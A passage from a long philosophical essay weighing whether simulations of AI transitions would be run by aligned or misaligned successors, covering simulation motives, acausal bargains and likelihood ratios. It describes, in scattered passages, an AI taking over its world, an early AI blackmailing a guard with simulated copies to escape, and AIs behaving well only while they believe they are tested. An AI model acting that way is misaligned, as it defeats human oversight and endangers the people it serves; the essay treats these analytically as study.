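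Leake's list is also incomplete. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about decision theory, argued in 2010 that you should think of yourself as all of your copies at once, simulated and unsimulated, and make decisions for all of them, instead of assigning a probability to being any particular one. Back then he gave much more weight to influencing the world through the unsimulated copies. Fifteen years later he gives the two about equal weight, partly because he has come to see many possible motives for running simulations, whereas the discussion in 2010 was mainly about interest in ancestors. (His weights express how much he cares about acting through each set of copies, so they are not estimates of the chance that we are simulated.)

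Two of the motives he lists, entertainment and the scientific study of what superintelligences exist, overlap with Leake's. He adds curiosity about aliens, the gathering of philosophical ideas, altruism, and acausal trade, in which two parties who cannot communicate each do something the other wants because each predicts that the other will reciprocate. An aligned successor seems more likely to be altruistic towards simulated people, though an AI could pick up some concern for others without having the goals its makers intended. Either kind of successor could be motivated by curiosity or trade, or by an interest in philosophical ideas if it is unsure what it ought to value.

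The answer depends on how much of its resources each kind of successor would devote to each motive for running simulations, not just on how many motives it has. Suppose that aligned successors had five motives for simulating AI transitions and devoted 10^-12 of their resources to each, while misaligned AIs had only one and devoted 10^-6 to it. If both had the same total resources and each simulation required the same amount, misaligned AIs would run 200,000 times as many simulations.

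## Why would an aligned civilisation simulate an AI transition?

For r_A to be high, aligned successors have to want to run many simulations, set them in this particular period, and include conscious people in them. Most of the suggested motives meet only one or two of these three conditions.

### Research and testing

Historians have only one history to study. In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, Greene asks whether we would be interested in complete simulations of human history and its countless variations if we had the technology. Many scientists surely would be, because they could change one decision, run the century again, and see what happened.

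*Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (2023), by the philosopher Bradford Saad, describes more specific uses. Researchers could estimate the risk of nuclear war by simulating many variations of the twenty-first century and counting how many include one. They could test whether a new technology tends to destroy the civilisations that build it by having a simulated civilisation build it first. They could also watch how a new AI behaves in a virtual world before releasing it.

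These uses are most valuable to a civilisation that hasn't got through its AI transition. An aligned successor already has, so it no longer needs to know whether its makers will survive building AI. Simulations that people run during their own transition don't count towards r_A.

Some research would still be worth doing afterwards. Saad suggests simulating possible futures before choosing one permanently, and using simulated evolution to test our moral beliefs. If creatures that evolved under slightly different conditions ended up with very different moral beliefs, that would be some reason to suspect that ours are accidents too. A successor about to devote whole galaxies to one idea of the good might well want to know this, but it would need to simulate evolution more than AI transitions. Saad's proposal to study how values spread and become permanent fits our period better, because an AI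 transition may be when a civilisation's values become fixed.

An aligned successor would presumably also keep designing new AIs and want to test them. An AI that knows it is in a test can behave well until its release. A simulated planet whose inhabitants are just learning to build AI might be a good place to find out what such an AI does when it thinks it could take over. Turchin and colleagues estimate that keeping early AIs in virtual worlds would take between ten and a few thousand simulations, which is very few for a civilisation with planet-sized computers.

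Saad argues that even a superintelligence might need simulations instead of working out the answers directly, because its computing power would still be limited. It could not predict a society exactly from the underlying physics, so it would have to approximate, and simulation is a common way to do that. But the more it approximates, the less likely it is that anybody in the simulation is conscious.

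Saad's own forecasts show how much difference this makes. He thinks it more than 90% likely that people will run thousands of large social simulations within the next century, if nothing halts technological progress. He gives only about 60% to conscious simulations becoming feasible, and if they do, about 75% to somebody running them on a large scale, knowingly or not. Together these give about 45%. Even then, he expects the simulations without conscious minds to be more numerous. (His forecasts are for our own civilisation, and cover simulations of every kind.)

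### Games, and bringing back the dead

If films and novels count as simulations, most of the simulations people make today are for entertainment, and Turchin and colleagues suggest this may stay true. They mention a proposal to give every human a personal universe. If a trillion people each had one, and one in a million set theirs during an AI transition, there would be a million simulations of AI transitions.

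They also point out that most people's lives would make boring games. A player who wanted to live through the AI transition would probably want to be somebody important. As with the simulated party, the computer would only have to simulate the people that player met, and even they might not be conscious. The number of games could therefore be enormous without adding many people like us.

Game designers might create conscious characters by mistake, though. Saad notes that dozens of simulated soldiers die in a typical round of a strategy game, and that the characters in today's games are presumably not conscious. If designers keep making their characters more realistic, they may not notice when the characters become conscious.

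Bringing back the dead is a kinder reason to simulate the past. In what Turchin and colleagues call a resurrection simulation, a superintelligent AI collects the records people left behind, simulates the world they lived in, and fills gaps in the records with random noise. When a simulated person dies, she wakes up in a much more interesting world.

This motive fits an aligned successor well, because the simulation is meant to benefit the people inside it. It also fits our period. People who died a few years before an aligned AI could have saved them would have left plenty of data, and some of their friends and children would still be alive to ask for them to be brought back.

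But Turchin and colleagues think that one run might be enough. If every aligned successor simulated its own transition only once, for this purpose, r_A would be 1. They also describe a reason to run more. A benevolent AI that worried other AIs were simulating people to torture them might run so many pleasant simulations of the same people that anyone with those people's experiences would probably be in a pleasant one. They question whether this is feasible or desirable.

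### Paying misaligned AIs to spare their makers

The motive that could require the most simulations is to bargain with AIs that have taken over. Turchin and colleagues mention an early version called "Nelson's attack". Humans promise now that if they ever have a benevolent AI, they will ask it to simulate all the hostile AIs they might have built instead. A hostile AI could then never be sure it was in the real world, so it might be afraid to harm anyone. Turchin and colleagues think this could take trillions of simulations.

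A later version of the bargain depends on payment rather than fear:

1. A civilisation solves alignment and comes to control a large part of the universe.
2. It spends a small fraction of its resources on simulating young species that are about to build AI. The simulations are good enough that an AI just capable of taking over its world can't tell whether that world is real.
3. When a misaligned AI takes over one of these worlds, the simulators watch what it does. They want it to prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI, leave the inhabitants free and unharmed, and change its own code so that it will never harm them later. It has to do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation.
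4. If the AI does all this, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in their own world. If it doesn't, they stop it, and it gets no planets.
5. Meanwhile, another misaligned AI has taken over in base reality. It can't rule out that it is in one of the simulations, so it spares its makers too.

Suppose the AI simply wants as many planets as possible. If its world is real, sparing its makers costs it one planet. If its world is a simulation of this kind, sparing them earns it ten. When its credence that it is in such a simulation is s, its expected gain from sparing them is

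10 × s - 1 × (1 - s)

planets. This is positive whenever s is more than 1/11, or about 9%.

Suppose that a hundred AI transitions in base reality leave a successor, and that fifty of those successors are aligned. Each aligned successor runs two simulations in which an AI takes over. There are then a hundred simulated takeovers and fifty real ones, so an AI that has just taken over should assign a probability of two thirds to being in a simulation. It can expect to gain a little over six planets by sparing its makers.

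If only one of the hundred successors were aligned, there would be ninety-nine real takeovers, and that one successor would have to run 198 simulations to produce the same credence. The rarer alignment is, the more simulations each aligned successor has to run. If they aim for k simulated takeovers for every real one, then

r_A = k × (1 - q) / q

When you put this into the odds formula, q cancels out and the odds that our simulator is aligned are k / r_M. If k is 2 and there is one simulation per misaligned AI, the odds are two to one, whether q is 0.5 or 0.01. This assumes that aligned successors can estimate q, have the resources to run the simulations, and run no transition simulations for other reasons, and that the simulated people are conscious. But if the bargain is the main motive, aligned simulators could be common even if alignment is rare.

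Under this bargain, aligned simulators would deliberately run transitions in which alignment fails, because an AI that already does what its makers want needs no incentive to spare them. The simulators might even make the inhabitants less coordinated and worse prepared than most real civilisations, so that the AI would suspect that a more competent species had succeeded at alignment and was now watching it.

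### Would anyone keep the bargain?

The aligned civilisation gives up resources so that misaligned AIs in other worlds will spare the people there, which is a form of acausal trade. It gets nothing for itself, since its own people are already safe. Slate Star Codex's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018) explains that the parties to such a trade wouldn't need to trust each other, because each could predict the other's choice from an accurate model of its mind.

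*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* makes a related proposal, in which such tests give strong agents a reason to protect weak ones. A commenter there objects that a powerful civilisation would have no reason to run them once it had solved alignment. People might promise to do so while they still fear dying, but they can't bind their descendants, or even themselves a million years later. An adult who swore at eight to spend his salary on comic books doesn't usually feel obliged to do it. And someone who cares equally about every planet would lose by giving up ten to save one.

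Supporters reply that very few people would have to keep the promise. If eight billion people divided the reachable universe equally, eighty of them would own a hundred-millionth of it. An AI may need to be offered much more than ten planets, because sparing humanity might delay its expansion into space. The philosopher Toby Ord calculates that each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach, or roughly one in five billion of those within reach now. The eighty people could give away that many galaxies fifty times.

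It is less clear that an aligned civilisation would need to run many simulations. An AI that cares only about its total expected reward should find one simulation with a prize of ten million planets as persuasive as a million simulations with ten planets each. Supporters of this bargain prefer the million, because the first AI to take over may reason more simply and count how many AIs in its position are simulated. So the same bargain could involve one simulation or a million, depending on how the simulators expect misaligned AIs to think.

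### Could they simulate the right AIs?

One critic of the bargain argued that the simulators could never match the AIs that really exist. Suppose the simulators can think of 2^N equally plausible histories, each with its own species and AI, but don't know which ones really happen. If they pick a history at random, the chance that it matches any particular AI's surroundings is 2^-N. An AI that examines its own code and surroundings should therefore divide the odds that it is in a simulation by 2^N.

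If N is only 20, that means dividing by about a million. An AI that would have given odds of two to one in favour of a simulation now gives odds of about two to a million, so it has no reason to give up a planet. The simulators could offset this by running a million times as many simulations, but N would really be far larger than 20, and they would have to reward every AI that cooperated.

The critic compared the problem to gas that starts compressed in one corner of a box and then spreads. It is easy to invent a plausible arrangement of the spread-out particles, but if you ran time backwards from it, the gas would almost never return to the corner. Similarly, it is much easier to invent a plausible AI than to find one that physics would produce from the beginning of the universe.

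The reply is that the AI doesn't know which histories really happen either. It may notice that its makers have two eyes, that gravity on their planet has a certain strength, and that the head of the company that built it has a certain name. But it had no more reason to expect these details in a real world than in a simulated one. From its point of view, a real transition also had a 2^-N chance of matching them all. The penalty applies to both possibilities and cancels out, so the odds are still two to one.

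On this view, the AI could escape the bargain only if it were better than the simulators at telling real histories from invented ones. That seems unlikely for a young AI on a single planet, because the simulators may have had millions of years and much more powerful AIs to help them.

The critic answered that the AI should prefer the simplest explanation of what it sees. The laws of physics and a location in the universe might be enough to explain a real world, but to explain a simulated one you would also have to say which of the 2^N possible simulations it was. The critic later conceded that this extra information might not be needed. The simulators and their computers are products of the same physics, so the histories they choose need not be more varied than the real ones. The simulators could also avoid inventing histories by finding an alien species that was about to build a misaligned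 AI, and testing that AI.

But if the simulators can find real aliens, they may not need to hide. They could openly offer to buy the makers of any misaligned AI they met. An AI that expected such an offer would have a reason to keep its makers alive, or at least keep copies of them. The bargain might then save many people without increasing r_A. Supporters would still run some simulations, in case an AI concluded that no friendly aliens were within its reach.

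### Would an aligned civilisation forbid it?

The main reason to expect a low r_A is that a realistic simulation of our time would contain a great deal of suffering, so people who share human values might refuse to create one. IEET's *Abolition and the Simulation Argument* connects this to the utilitarian philosopher David Pearce's view that we have a strong duty to abolish suffering in all sentient life.

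Bostrom doubts that creating a human race is clearly wrong, since we tend to think it very good that ours exists. But even if an aligned successor wanted there to be more people, it wouldn't have to give them lives like ours. It could use the same computers to create people who never got cancer or lived through a war.

If conscious simulations become feasible, Saad gives only about a 5% chance that humans will universally enforce a ban on them. That may be too low for aligned successors, because a superintelligent AI that its makers put in charge of every large computer could enforce a ban far better than any government.

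Simulators who took the suffering seriously might find ways to reduce it. They could make most of the inhabitants non-conscious, and the bargain would still work because the AI in the simulation couldn't tell the difference. If real AIs are conscious, the simulated AI would have to be conscious too, because otherwise a conscious AI would know that its world was real. Turchin and colleagues suggest that a simulation might model in detail only the people who could affect the outcome, perhaps the thousand or so who work on preventing global catastrophes. That would spare nearly everyone else, but eight million such simulations would contain only as many conscious people as one full simulation of the Earth.

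Turchin and colleagues also suggest switching off people's experiences whenever their pain becomes too intense, and giving them bleak, false memories of the pain. This would remove the worst moments while keeping everyone conscious most of the time.

The simulators could also compensate people afterwards. As Bostrom points out, ending a simulation doesn't have to mean ending the people in it. Supporters of the bargain say that everyone in the simulations should eventually be glad to have existed, and that if the simulators can't avoid creating conscious humans, they should give them an afterlife. Some people would still object that a good life afterwards can't make up for a terrible one, especially when nobody agreed to the arrangement. Providing afterlives would also mean that a fixed amount of computing could run far fewer simulations. If the simulation lasts thirty years and the afterlife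 ten thousand, the afterlife takes over three hundred times as much computing.

Even if most members of an aligned civilisation wanted a ban, a few dissenters could greatly increase the number of simulations. If each transition simulation takes about 10^36 operations, as assumed earlier, a planet-mass computer could run around thirty trillion in a year. If someone did this for a year in just one of every million aligned successors, r_A would average thirty million, even if nobody else ran any. Saad warns that large simulations could be hard to detect, because they might fit into a small space or run on computers that outsiders can't inspect. An AI powerful enough to watch everything might still catch them, but its makers may not have wanted to live under that much surveillance.

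Some aligned successors may also not want a ban, because their makers were callous or believed that simulated people can't be conscious. Saad gives the example of an AI with the values of an otherwise virtuous human who is indifferent to suffering inside computer programs. It could treat every human outside its computers kindly and still run billions of transition simulations.

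## Why would a misaligned AI simulate one?

An AI that wants only paperclips wouldn't play games set in the past or try to bring back the dead. It would simulate an AI transition only if it expected to end up with more paperclips as a result. *Our Reality*, which the economist James Miller wrote with Alexey Turchin, explains how that could happen. The argument has four premises:

1. We are likely to build a paperclip maximizer.
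2. Humans are not very unusual among species that develop advanced technology, so other species often build paperclip maximizers too.
3. Nearly any such AI will spend significant resources on working out what other superintelligences it will eventually meet.
4. We should expect to be in whichever kind of simulation contains the most conscious observers like us.

The third premise relies on instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as resources and security. An AI that wants to make paperclips and an AI that wants to prove theorems would both be worse off if a rival conquered them.

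If the first two premises are right, q is not close to 1, and if the third is right, r_M may be high. The fourth is the usual step from counting simulated people to believing that you are one. But the conclusion also depends on misaligned AIs running more of these simulations than aligned successors do, which is not among the four premises. To support this claim, Miller and Turchin rely largely on features of our world, such as the suffering in it.

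### What the AI would gain

Miller and Turchin suggest that the AI would use the results to decide how much to spend on weapons. It might have to decide long before it met another civilisation. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, model civilisations that spread through space until they meet. They estimate that each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. They also infer that these civilisations expand very fast, because otherwise we would probably see their territory in the sky. If they are right, an AI would get little warning before meeting one.

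Suppose an AI expects to hold a million galaxies. Building enough weapons to keep out any neighbour would use 10,000 galaxies' worth of resources. Without them, an aggressive neighbour would take 200,000 galaxies. The weapons are worth building if the chance of an aggressive neighbour is above 5%.

The AI considers it equally likely that 20% of its possible neighbours are aggressive and that only 1% are. With no more information, it should build the weapons, which means giving up 10,000 galaxies. If it could learn from simulations which figure was right, it would build them in the 20% case and go without them in the 1% case, where it would lose 2,000 galaxies on average. Its expected loss would fall from 10,000 galaxies to 6,000, and the 4,000 saved is far more than the planet-sized computer needed to run the simulations.

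A reader asked how often such an advanced simulator would have anything left to learn. A co-author of the post replied that he was assuming a simulation would take very few resources relative to the value of learning about enemies and trading partners. He compared running one to sending a long-range bomber to photograph Japan during the Second World War.

A misaligned AI could also benefit from learning about its trading partners early. If many rivals value living planets, an AI that knows this can leave some intact and exchange them later for something it wants, which it couldn't do if it had already used them all as raw material.

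### Why simulate the makers?

A misaligned AI might study other AIs by simulating the animals that build them. According to the post, this is because evolution can produce far fewer kinds of mind than there are possible kinds of superintelligence. An AI could have almost any goal, so listing the possible goals wouldn't help much in working out which are common. Evolved creatures all come from ancestors that survived and reproduced, which limits what they are likely to want. A simulator could create many such species, let them develop technology, and record what sort of AI each was about to build.

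A misaligned AI would already know its own makers' history well, but one history is a poor guide to others. *Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI* proposes the Monte Carlo method, which means repeating a process many times with small random changes and counting the outcomes. The same species might build an obedient AI in one run and a disobedient one in the next, because a different company finished first. To save computing power, the AI would focus its reruns on the thoughts of the people with the most influence on the outcome.

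Miller and Turchin expect each run to stop around the time the simulated species loses control. A simulated superintelligence might influence the world outside, and unsimulated AIs of the same kind might treat the simulation as a hostile act. *Modeling distant superintelligences*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes similar dangers. The simulated AI might break out, or the AI modelling it might give in to its blackmail.

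But a simulator that stops there still has the hard step of inferring what a superintelligence will want from the last stages of its makers' work. One reader of *Our Reality* compares this to studying human psychology from the single-celled organisms we evolved from. He would rather build weapons and study game theory. The comparison probably goes too far. Evolution doesn't aim to preserve an organism's goals, but an AI has a strong reason to preserve its own, since it will achieve less of what it wants now if it later wants something else. The goals it starts with may therefore be a good guide to its goals a billion years later.

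Another reader doubts that humans are clever enough to design an AI the simulator hasn't already thought of. That may be true, but the simulator could imagine every possible rival and still not know which are common.

### How many runs would it need?

A random sample of about 10,000 transitions would usually be enough to estimate the share of aggressive AIs to within one percentage point. Estimating it to within a tenth of a point would take about a million. The AI might need more if some very rare kind of rival was especially dangerous. To see ten examples of a rival that appears once in a million transitions, it would have to simulate about ten million.

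It could also choose its runs more efficiently, by spending most of them on civilisations whose transitions have uncertain outcomes. A reader of the post illustrates this with a program that tests a poker strategy. Instead of playing 100 million random hands, the program deals 100,000 starting positions and plays each one a hundred times. In most of them the player folds every time, so there is nothing more to learn. The program then picks the 10,000 positions with the most variable results and plays each of those a thousand times. The two rounds take 20 million hands in total, and later rounds can concentrate on the most uncertain moments within each hand.

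The need for information also grows more slowly than a successor's territory. Suppose that the expected loss from misjudging its rivals is proportional to its territory, R, and inversely proportional to the number of runs, n. Each run costs c. Then the total cost is

a × R / n + c × n

where a is a constant. This is lowest when n is the square root of a × R / c, so a successor with a hundred times as much territory should run only ten times as many simulations.

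This weakens the argument that misaligned AIs dominate because they own more. In an earlier example, nine aligned successors held one galaxy each and a misaligned AI held a thousand. When all ten used the same share of their resources for simulations, the chance of an aligned simulator was 0.9%. If all ten only wanted to learn about their rivals, the misaligned AI would run about 32 times as many simulations as each of the others, raising the chance to about 22%.

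### Aligned successors have rivals too

An aligned successor that spreads through space could also lose territory to an aggressive neighbour or miss a good trade, so the wish to learn about rivals raises r_A as well as r_M. If this were the only motive for simulating, and aligned and misaligned successors acted on it equally, the chance that our simulator is aligned would be q.

Both aligned and misaligned AIs could have other reasons to run the same simulations. Turchin and colleagues suggest that an AI might want to know what proportion of AIs could cause suffering on an astronomical scale, though an aligned successor would probably care about this more than a paperclip maximizer would. A misaligned AI that improves itself would also have to test its new versions, as an aligned successor would, because a version that stopped valuing paperclips would be a disaster by a paperclip maximizer's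 standards.

A misaligned AI might run simulations for blackmail, a motive that aligned successors presumably lack. Turchin and colleagues describe an early, hostile AI that simulates its owners so that they can't be sure whether they are the originals. It could tell a guard that it is running a thousand copies of him and will punish every copy that refuses to let it out. They estimate that this would take between ten and a few thousand simulations. Once the AI had escaped, it would have no further use for the simulations, so they would add little to r_M.

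The bigger difference is moral restraint. If nine in ten aligned successors refuse to run these simulations because of the suffering involved, the chance that our simulator is aligned falls to about 9%, even with q at 0.5.

Turchin and colleagues make a similar argument about benevolent AIs. If these AIs refuse to simulate people who suffer, there will be fewer simulations, and most of those left will have indifferent or evil hosts. They suggest that the chance that we are simulated might fall only from 99.999% to 99.9%. Even that drop would require benevolent AIs to give up about 99% of all simulations.

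The bargain with misaligned AIs would not make up for this restraint. It might require the aligned successors to simulate only two takeovers for every real one. If each misaligned AI runs 10,000 simulations to learn about its rivals, the odds that a simulated AI's simulator is aligned are 2 to 10,000. The aligned successors would have no reason to run as many. But an AI choosing whether to spare its makers can ignore the misaligned AIs' simulations if those always stop before that choice.

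A misaligned AI might have strategic reasons for restraint. In *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation* (2025), a letter to the simulator, Miller and Turchin warn that it may one day meet an aligned AI that protects the species that built it. This rival might judge the simulator partly by how it had treated civilisations like ours. The warning would matter more if the rival could find out what the simulator's computers had been running a billion years earlier. The simulator would also want to know how common such rivals are, and it might run simulations to find out.

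The aligned side may also have practical reasons for restraint. Arbital recommends designing the first advanced AI so that it doesn't think about alien civilisations, unless its makers are extremely confident in its values. Thinking about them could expose the AI to blackmail, and it might harm conscious beings by modelling them in too much detail. Following this advice might keep r_A low for a while, but an aligned successor could lift the ban once it trusted its AI. An AI that escaped with the ban still in place might not run such simulations either.

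### Would it need conscious people?

Miller and Turchin say the post's thesis could be false if, for example, the most efficient simulations contain nobody conscious, or the AI can estimate what its rivals are like without simulating anything. Perhaps game theory pushes all superintelligences towards such similar behaviour that they can predict each other without knowing who built them.

A paperclip maximizer would take any of these shortcuts that worked, even though a full simulation would use very few resources compared with those of 4,000 galaxies. If a simpler model gave the same answer with a thousandth of the resources, the AI would use that model and make paperclips with what it saved.

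Some readers think a misaligned AI would still have to simulate brains in detail, because the brains must make decisions as evolved creatures would. One of these readers guesses that about a trillion operations per second for each brain, or a few hundred trillion, might be enough. This is generally below the range Bostrom cites. Simulations would then take less computation, but it is unclear whether a brain simplified that far would be conscious.

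A commenter on Katja Grace's post *are we so good to simulate* asks why the simulated brains would need so much detail when chatbots can already pass for people. Chatbots learned to do that from an enormous amount of text that real people wrote, and an AI that wanted to predict a species it had invented would have no such records. It might have to simulate the species in detail a few times, then use the results to train a model that takes less compute, and use that model for the remaining runs.

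If an AI ran a thousand detailed simulations and a million rough ones, r_M would be a thousand, assuming that only the detailed ones contained conscious people. Simulated people would still easily outnumber unsimulated ones, unless successors are extremely rare. An aligned successor could use the same method, and it would have a moral reason to run as few detailed simulations as possible.

Turchin and colleagues take the objection further. If consciousness takes a lot of computation to simulate and has no practical use, most simulated people will lack it, so your being conscious is evidence that you are not simulated. They also mention the opposite possibility, that consciousness is a general side effect of computation. In that case, even models that use fairly little computation might contain someone conscious, and the AI would have no reason to prevent it.

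### What if it never meets anyone?

Miller and Turchin accept that intelligent life might be so rare, and the universe expanding so fast, that the AI would almost certainly never meet a rival. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) asked why we see no aliens among so many stars. After properly accounting for the uncertainty in the relevant science, they found a substantial probability that we are alone in the observable universe. Hanson and colleagues infer a more crowded universe by assuming that expanding civilisations explain why we appeared so early.

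Searches of the sky have not settled the matter. According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), a survey for the waste heat of galaxy-wide civilisations found no obvious cases, but it could have missed machines that spread quietly. If we are simulated, our sky may also be a poor guide to base reality.

In the weapons example, the AI was certain to have a neighbour. If the chance were only one in ten, the weapons would not be worth having even if 20% of possible neighbours were aggressive, because they would save 4,000 galaxies on average but require giving up 10,000. The AI would stay unarmed whatever the simulations showed, so it would have no reason to run them for this decision. The simulations become useful only when the chance of having a neighbour is above one in four.

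Acausal trade could give a misaligned AI a reason to study AIs it will never meet. Tom Davidson argues in *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade* that any simulation of our period would contain information useful for this trade, such as who holds power after the transition, what they value, and whether they want to trade. He thinks even someone who ran the simulation for entertainment would sell the information to the traders, who would then run fewer simulations themselves.

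One reply is that nobody yet has a theory of rational choice reliable enough to show that acausal trade makes sense. Another is that there may be too many civilisations to simulate them all, so each trader could only study a sample. An AI might then hope to benefit from other traders' generosity without running any simulations, and if enough AIs did this, the trade could collapse. On the second point, Davidson's side argues that if every civilisation simulates a million others, each can expect a million others to simulate it, and they could agree to reward only those they see rewarding others.

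Traders may also not need simulations. If two AIs simulate each other, each simulated AI must itself be simulating the other, and so on. Some researchers argue that it would take much less computation for each AI to use general reasoning to prove what the other will do. A commenter on Grace's post agrees that such reasoning might provide most of the information, but still expects many simulations, because each method becomes less useful the more it is used.

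### Better uses for the computing power

Grace accepts that simulating all of human history might take very little of an advanced civilisation's resources. But if those resources are finite and the civilisation could do an astronomical number of things that each take very little, it will do only a few of them. So the small amount of resources needed doesn't show that anyone will run the simulations. A commenter replies that, as far as we know, there is only one original version of us, so a few simulations would be enough to make us unsure which version we are.

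Another sceptic doubts that a superintelligence would have any strong incentive to simulate us. He says that even with enormous resources, he would never collect thousands of stones and arrange them in piles of prime numbers. The best argument he has heard for such an incentive is that superintelligences might use simulations to predict each other's preferences, but he reports that the researcher who suggested this still thought it unlikely. He thinks an AI would need to find simulations useful and also have no better way to get the same result.

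He suggests that an AI might prefer to plan for war or cooperation with other AIs. But these simulations would be run to help with that planning, so this part of his objection doesn't refute the third premise. It is still unclear whether the AI could plan just as well without them.

Someone who used to share his doubts changed her mind when she considered the origin of life. Humans are far more complex than the first living things, yet many of us would be very interested in a simulation of how life began. The comparison fits because one reason we study the origin of life is to estimate how common life is on other planets. But a biologist who wanted only that estimate would not simulate every molecule in an ancient ocean if a rough chemical model gave the same answer.

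## Does our world look more like one kind of simulation than the other?

Aligned and misaligned successors may differ in what they put into their simulations as well as in how many they run. If people in one kind's simulations often see something that people in the other kind's rarely see, then seeing it should change our view of who our simulator is. The rule is to multiply the odds of an aligned simulator by

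share of aligned successors' simulations that have the feature / share of misaligned successors' simulations that have it

Statisticians call this fraction a likelihood ratio. In the earlier case, aligned successors run 100 transition simulations and misaligned ones run 90, so the odds that aligned successors run ours are 1.11 to 1. Suppose that 10% of the aligned successors' simulations and 90% of the misaligned successors' simulations contain unrelieved suffering, meaning that conscious people suffer and nobody ever makes it up to them. The ratio is then one ninth, so finding such suffering in our world would lower the odds to about 0.12 to 1, a chance of 11%. Counting gives the same answer, because 10 aligned simulations and 81 misaligned ones contain such suffering, and 10 out of 91 is 11%.

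If a feature is equally common in both kinds of simulation, the likelihood ratio is 1 and observing the feature doesn't change the odds, however strange it seems.

The suffering in our world can easily be counted twice as evidence against an aligned simulator. In the case where q is 0.5, the chance of an aligned simulator is only about 9% because nine in ten aligned successors refuse to simulate people who suffer. It would be a mistake to divide the odds by ten again, which gives 1%, on the grounds that most aligned successors wouldn't allow the suffering we see. The 9% already excludes the successors that refuse. The rest allow as much suffering as misaligned AIs do, so the right ratio is 1 and the chance is still 9%. A second adjustment makes sense only if some aligned successors respond to their scruples by running kinder simulations instead of running none.

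### Suffering

Miller and Turchin argue in *Our Reality* that suffering points to an indifferent simulator. Many people would think it wrong to create a world like ours, where conscious beings suffer without knowing that they are in a simulation. Miller and Turchin therefore count the suffering as some evidence against a simulation made for entertainment or out of interest in ancestors. A paperclip maximizer wouldn't care whether its simulation contained suffering. One sceptic about friendly simulators similarly argues that if they cared about our well-being and were willing to be kind, we would probably not be here.

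However, nobody has observed *unrelieved* suffering. You feel your own pain and see other people behave as if they were in pain, but you can't see whether they are conscious or what happens to them after they die.

Compensation after death could make a large difference. In the example, 90 of the 100 aligned simulations contain no unrelieved suffering. Suppose that 60 of those look like our world because the simulators give everyone a good afterlife but never mention it beforehand, and that all 90 misaligned simulations also look like our world. Together with the 10 aligned simulations that do contain unrelieved suffering, that makes 160 simulations that match what we see, 70 of which have aligned simulators. The chance of an aligned simulator is then about 44%. It was 53% before we looked at the suffering, and it would be 11% if we could tell that the suffering was unrelieved.

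A weaker reply is that the bystanders may not be conscious. One reader of the post thinks even an aligned AI might run such a simulation, since it could fake most of the suffering, and the people who directly affect the development of AI arguably nearly all lead good lives. Suppose each of the 60 aligned simulations has a thousand conscious people and billions of convincing fakes. Together they contain only 60,000 conscious people, so if you are conscious and lead an ordinary life, you are almost certainly in a full simulation. Only 10 of the 100 full simulations have aligned simulators, so the chance that yours are aligned is about 10%.

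For someone important enough to be among the thousand, the chance is still 44%, because every simulation includes a conscious version of her.

Misaligned AIs might also leave out conscious bystanders. Another forum commenter says that if he were an AI running these simulations, he would fake most of the suffering if he were aligned to be nice, and probably also if he weren't, because it would be more efficient. If misaligned AIs did this in 80 of their 90 simulations, ten full simulations of each kind would remain, and an ordinary person would be equally likely to have an aligned or a misaligned simulator. So being an ordinary, conscious person who suffers is evidence of a misaligned simulator only if aligned successors leave out conscious bystanders more often than misaligned ones do. Aligned successors probably would, because they have a moral reason to do it as well as the gain in efficiency.

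Finally, the simulators could fully control their AI and not care about the people they simulate. In *Let's Hope We Don't Live in a Simulation* (2022), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel starts from the simulations that people run now, most of which are games or scientific studies that end quickly. He concludes that anyone who takes the simulation hypothesis seriously has to accept that our creator might be "a sadistic adolescent gamer about to unleash Godzilla". If that gamer's AI does what he tells it to, he belongs to an aligned successor. Deliberate cruelty would fit him better than it would fit a paperclip maximizer, which would gain nothing from it.

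Schwitzgebel doesn't claim to know that our simulators are like this. If today's simulations are a poor guide to theirs, he says, we know even less about what to expect. One reader asked whether our world was any less likely to be run by benevolent therapists, trying to bring out our best selves, than by capricious gamers. Another suggested that the simulators could be bored immortals who erase their memories to live as mortals again. Schwitzgebel replied "who knows?" to the second reader, and added that people in an advanced civilisation might also simulate history or run simulations for science.

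If he is right, nobody can supply the 90% and the 10% in the example. I still think suffering counts somewhat against an aligned simulator. An aligned successor's simulation might look as bad as our world for several reasons, but it is hard to think of any reason for a misaligned AI to make its simulations pleasant. That makes the ratio less than 1, though perhaps not by much, because many of the reasons an aligned simulation might look bad would leave no trace that we could see.

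### A date just before superintelligence

Miller and Turchin say their theory explains why we live so close to the arrival of superintelligence. If that event matters more than any other, living this close to it is strange unless most conscious beings live in simulations of this period.

That may be a reason to think we are in a transition simulation, but it can't help show who runs the simulation. The rates r_A and r_M count only simulations set in this period, so the odds formula already accounts for the date. Multiplying by a ratio for the date would again be double counting.

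The date is some evidence about the simulation's purpose. A commenter on Katja Grace's *are we so good to simulate* guesses that perhaps half of all simulations run for science or acausal trade would put people roughly where we seem to be, with superintelligence fairly close and our decisions affecting who ends up with power. Simulations run for amusement could be set in any century. If only one in fifty were set in ours, the date would multiply the odds of science or trade over amusement by 25. But both kinds of successor could be interested in science or trade.

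The post's authors also find it odd that they, and probably their readers, are so interested in superintelligence. Few people are, and if the subject is as important as they think, it seems a strange coincidence to be one of them. A critic of this sort of reasoning replies that these people are not a random sample of humanity. The curiosity that leads someone to read about simulations and observers also tends to lead her to AI, and often to a job in it. Nearly everyone who reads an argument about simulated AI transitions will be interested in AI, whether or not the world is simulated and whoever is simulating it. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1. (This explains why the readers are interested in AI, but it doesn't explain why they were born just before superintelligence and not in the Bronze Age.)

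Miller and Turchin also list our haste among these features, describing a "peculiar stupidity" that drives us to race towards a paperclip maximizer. They think wiser species appear in fewer simulations because far fewer possible AIs serve their makers than don't, so the simulator needs a smaller sample to learn about those that do. But an aligned successor that wanted to learn about its rivals would choose to simulate careless species for the same reason, and one that wanted to bargain with misaligned AIs would also choose careless species.

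### A sky without visible aliens

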